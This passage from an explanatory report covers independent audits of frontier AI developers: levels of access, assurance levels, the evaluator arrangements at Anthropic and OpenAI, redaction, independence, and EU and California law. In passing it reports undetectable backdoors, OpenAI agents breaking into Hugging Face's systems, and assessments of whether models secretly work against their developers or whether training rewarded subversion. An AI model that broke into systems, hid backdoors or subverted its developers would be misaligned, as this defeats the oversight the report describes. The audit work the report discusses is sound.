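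Neither kind of access shows whether the developers trained the chatbot on those 520 requests, or how many versions they tried before one passed. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to find out. This access also helps the auditor trace a fault to a dataset or a design decision, and aim new tests at whatever the developers left out.

Outside-the-box access gives an auditor records of how a model was made, but not access to the model itself. An auditor who can't run the model can't attack it, so a thorough audit needs both the records and the model. Even then, some faults can stay hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a customer can have the complete model and its training data and still be unable to detect a backdoor.

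Some companies have argued for less access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who cite the claim, call it unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for some questions, since the best way to measure a filter's false positive rate is to run the filter. But auditors can't get a list of the files a model was trained on by querying it.

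Developers also worry about theft. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. Auditors may still learn about the developers' methods.

As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had used black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always report what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing that.

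### What auditors take on trust

An auditor with generous access may still have to trust much of what the company says, such as that the training data it discloses are all the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much an audit depends on such trust. The paper applies the levels to "frontier" developers, whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

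| Level | What the auditors take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company provides. Conclusions are mainly about one system. | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says. Auditors see more non-public information and assess risks across the company. | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
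| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, with a wider view of the company's systems and processes. | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a significant deception. | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues say that neither the technology nor the organisations needed for the top two levels exist yet, and they call for research and pilot audits to develop them. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where ruling out deception requires an auditor to know that the disclosed records are genuine and that the company has disclosed every relevant model and training run. Even a proof of training like Liu and Sharma's can't reveal a second model that the company never mentioned.

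The proposal also calls for audits of whole organisations. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a chatbot is very hard to attack when its safety classifiers are running, but that finding would not cover staff who use the same model without the classifiers, or a thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded server. Some of these risks exist even if the company never releases the model, so an audit limited to products would miss them.

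The more an audit covers, the more it may resemble a general certificate of good management, and the privacy seals that Edelman studied show how badly such a certificate can mislead. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected, and they want a separate body to oversee the auditors. Auditors should state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions should expire when those assumptions stop being true. An audit of a malware filter that changes every week might expire very quickly.

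The paper also proposes rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies couldn't seek out a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits.

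In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The promises came after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access".

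On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them when a question requires it.

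OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on the task: copies of models saved during training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with staff. On paper that is a lot of outside-the-box access, but each assessor gets it only for an agreed question. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the individual terms.

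| Company and assessor | What the assessor examines | Team and duration | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can publicly dispute them. |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
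| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase, with a second assessment under discussion | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information. |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | As for METR, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. |
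| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models' internals during training | First phase | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and also publishes findings. |

METR's role at Anthropic is the broadest of the five. It can comment on the company's practices, while none of OpenAI's assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than METR had proposed. But a narrow assessment can still examine how a model was trained. One of the four claims that Apollo Research will assess is that training did not reward models for subversion. To check this claim, which querying the finished model could not settle, Apollo will have training data and records of interventions during training.

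Anthropic gives most evaluators less access than it gives METR. It sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

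Assessors also differ in what they may learn from employees. Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague who works on risk. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on an approved list can contact Apollo Research, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

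The confirmation rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of reports. It also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know, such as whether a manager told a team to skip a test. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Employees may be less willing to speak if the company will know about the conversation. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews for all such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

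### What redaction does to a report

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers an earlier METR project, separate from the new arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

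METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. That is a serious reason, but outsiders can't judge how well it applies to each redaction. They have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

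This is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, provided METR is willing to disagree with it, and there is some evidence that it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

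Redaction doesn't always remove so much. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Every process audit could include such a statement without revealing any of the company's secrets.

### Small teams, funding and commercial ties

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security companies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and some things will go unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

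A small team can still learn a lot by sampling. Suppose a company has 20,000 records of safety incidents, and the auditors read 600 of them at random and find that staff handled every one properly. By the rule of three, the share of mishandled incidents is probably below 0.5%. That rules out widespread carelessness, but up to 100 mishandled incidents could remain, and the only one that matters might be among them. The calculation also assumes the auditors draw from a complete list. If the company leaves embarrassing incidents off the list, a larger team would not find them either.

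An assessment team's size matters less than its freedom to choose what to inspect. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objected that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the programme a quiet retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

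Both companies also chose their assessors and negotiated the terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The terms Anthropic announced ten days later were much more generous than those reported. Public attention may have helped, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

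Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away after a critical report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes METR's position as far from the standards of independence that apply to bank examiners.

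METR has less financial reason to please the companies it inspects than an auditor whose clients pay its fees. It took no payment from Anthropic for the 11-week project, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. But METR can't do this work without access, so it could still have a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant access. A legal right to inspect would remove that dependence, but the payment reforms proposed by Brundage and colleagues would not.

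Goodfire is harder to describe as independent. It sells a platform for analysing models' internals, and the main readers of its work at OpenAI will be OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, and its work may well improve OpenAI's models. Still, an assessor whose main job is to inform outsiders deserves more weight.

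An assessor who works for competing companies faces a different conflict, because they might carry one company's secrets to another. Companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having employees watch the evaluators work. METR separates its teams instead. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, and METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with code names for unreleased models. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for an assessor to notice that two companies have made the same mistake.

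*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor normally checks definite claims against settled methods, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that neither exists for this risk. Cotra also argues that standards can develop only if other researchers can see the evidence, which private expert judgement doesn't allow. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that openness alone can't work, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret them.

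The two positions conflict less over the simpler measurements of a modelling process. An auditor can already get a definite answer on whether any training file is newer than the oldest test file, without publishing any files. Cotra's objection applies much more strongly to a conclusion such as "training did not reward subversion", because experts don't yet agree on what evidence would establish it.

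### Where the law requires process evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to accept independent assessment, but neither company's commitment comes from a general legal duty to admit auditors. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring records for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data management and record-keeping. The technical documentation must state where the training data came from and include signed and dated test reports.

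The EU AI Act requires process evidence as well as test results, but it seldom requires an outsider to check them. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own compliance. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the rules for those uses start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and setting August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The latest consolidated text may therefore give different dates.

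Many models that face attackers fall outside these rules. The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from one of the main high-risk categories, and the entry on credit scoring exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. A malware filter or a fraud detector may therefore not be high-risk in law.

Large chatbots come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document the training and testing process and give the documentation to the authorities on request. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Commission can fine developers under these rules from August 2, 2026.

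California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It doesn't itself require an outside audit. The state's privacy regulations require cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk. The first reports are due by April 1, 2028, from businesses with annual revenue above $100 million. Auditors may not base their findings mainly on management's assurances and must rely on evidence such as documents, samples and interviews, a principle that would suit model audits too.

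A company buying a malware filter can get similar rights only by contract. It could ask to have an auditor of its choice trace a random sample of training files and read the tuning log, and to get a written list of anything the vendor refused to show. If the vendor won't agree, other customers could ask for the same terms, since one auditor's report can serve them all.
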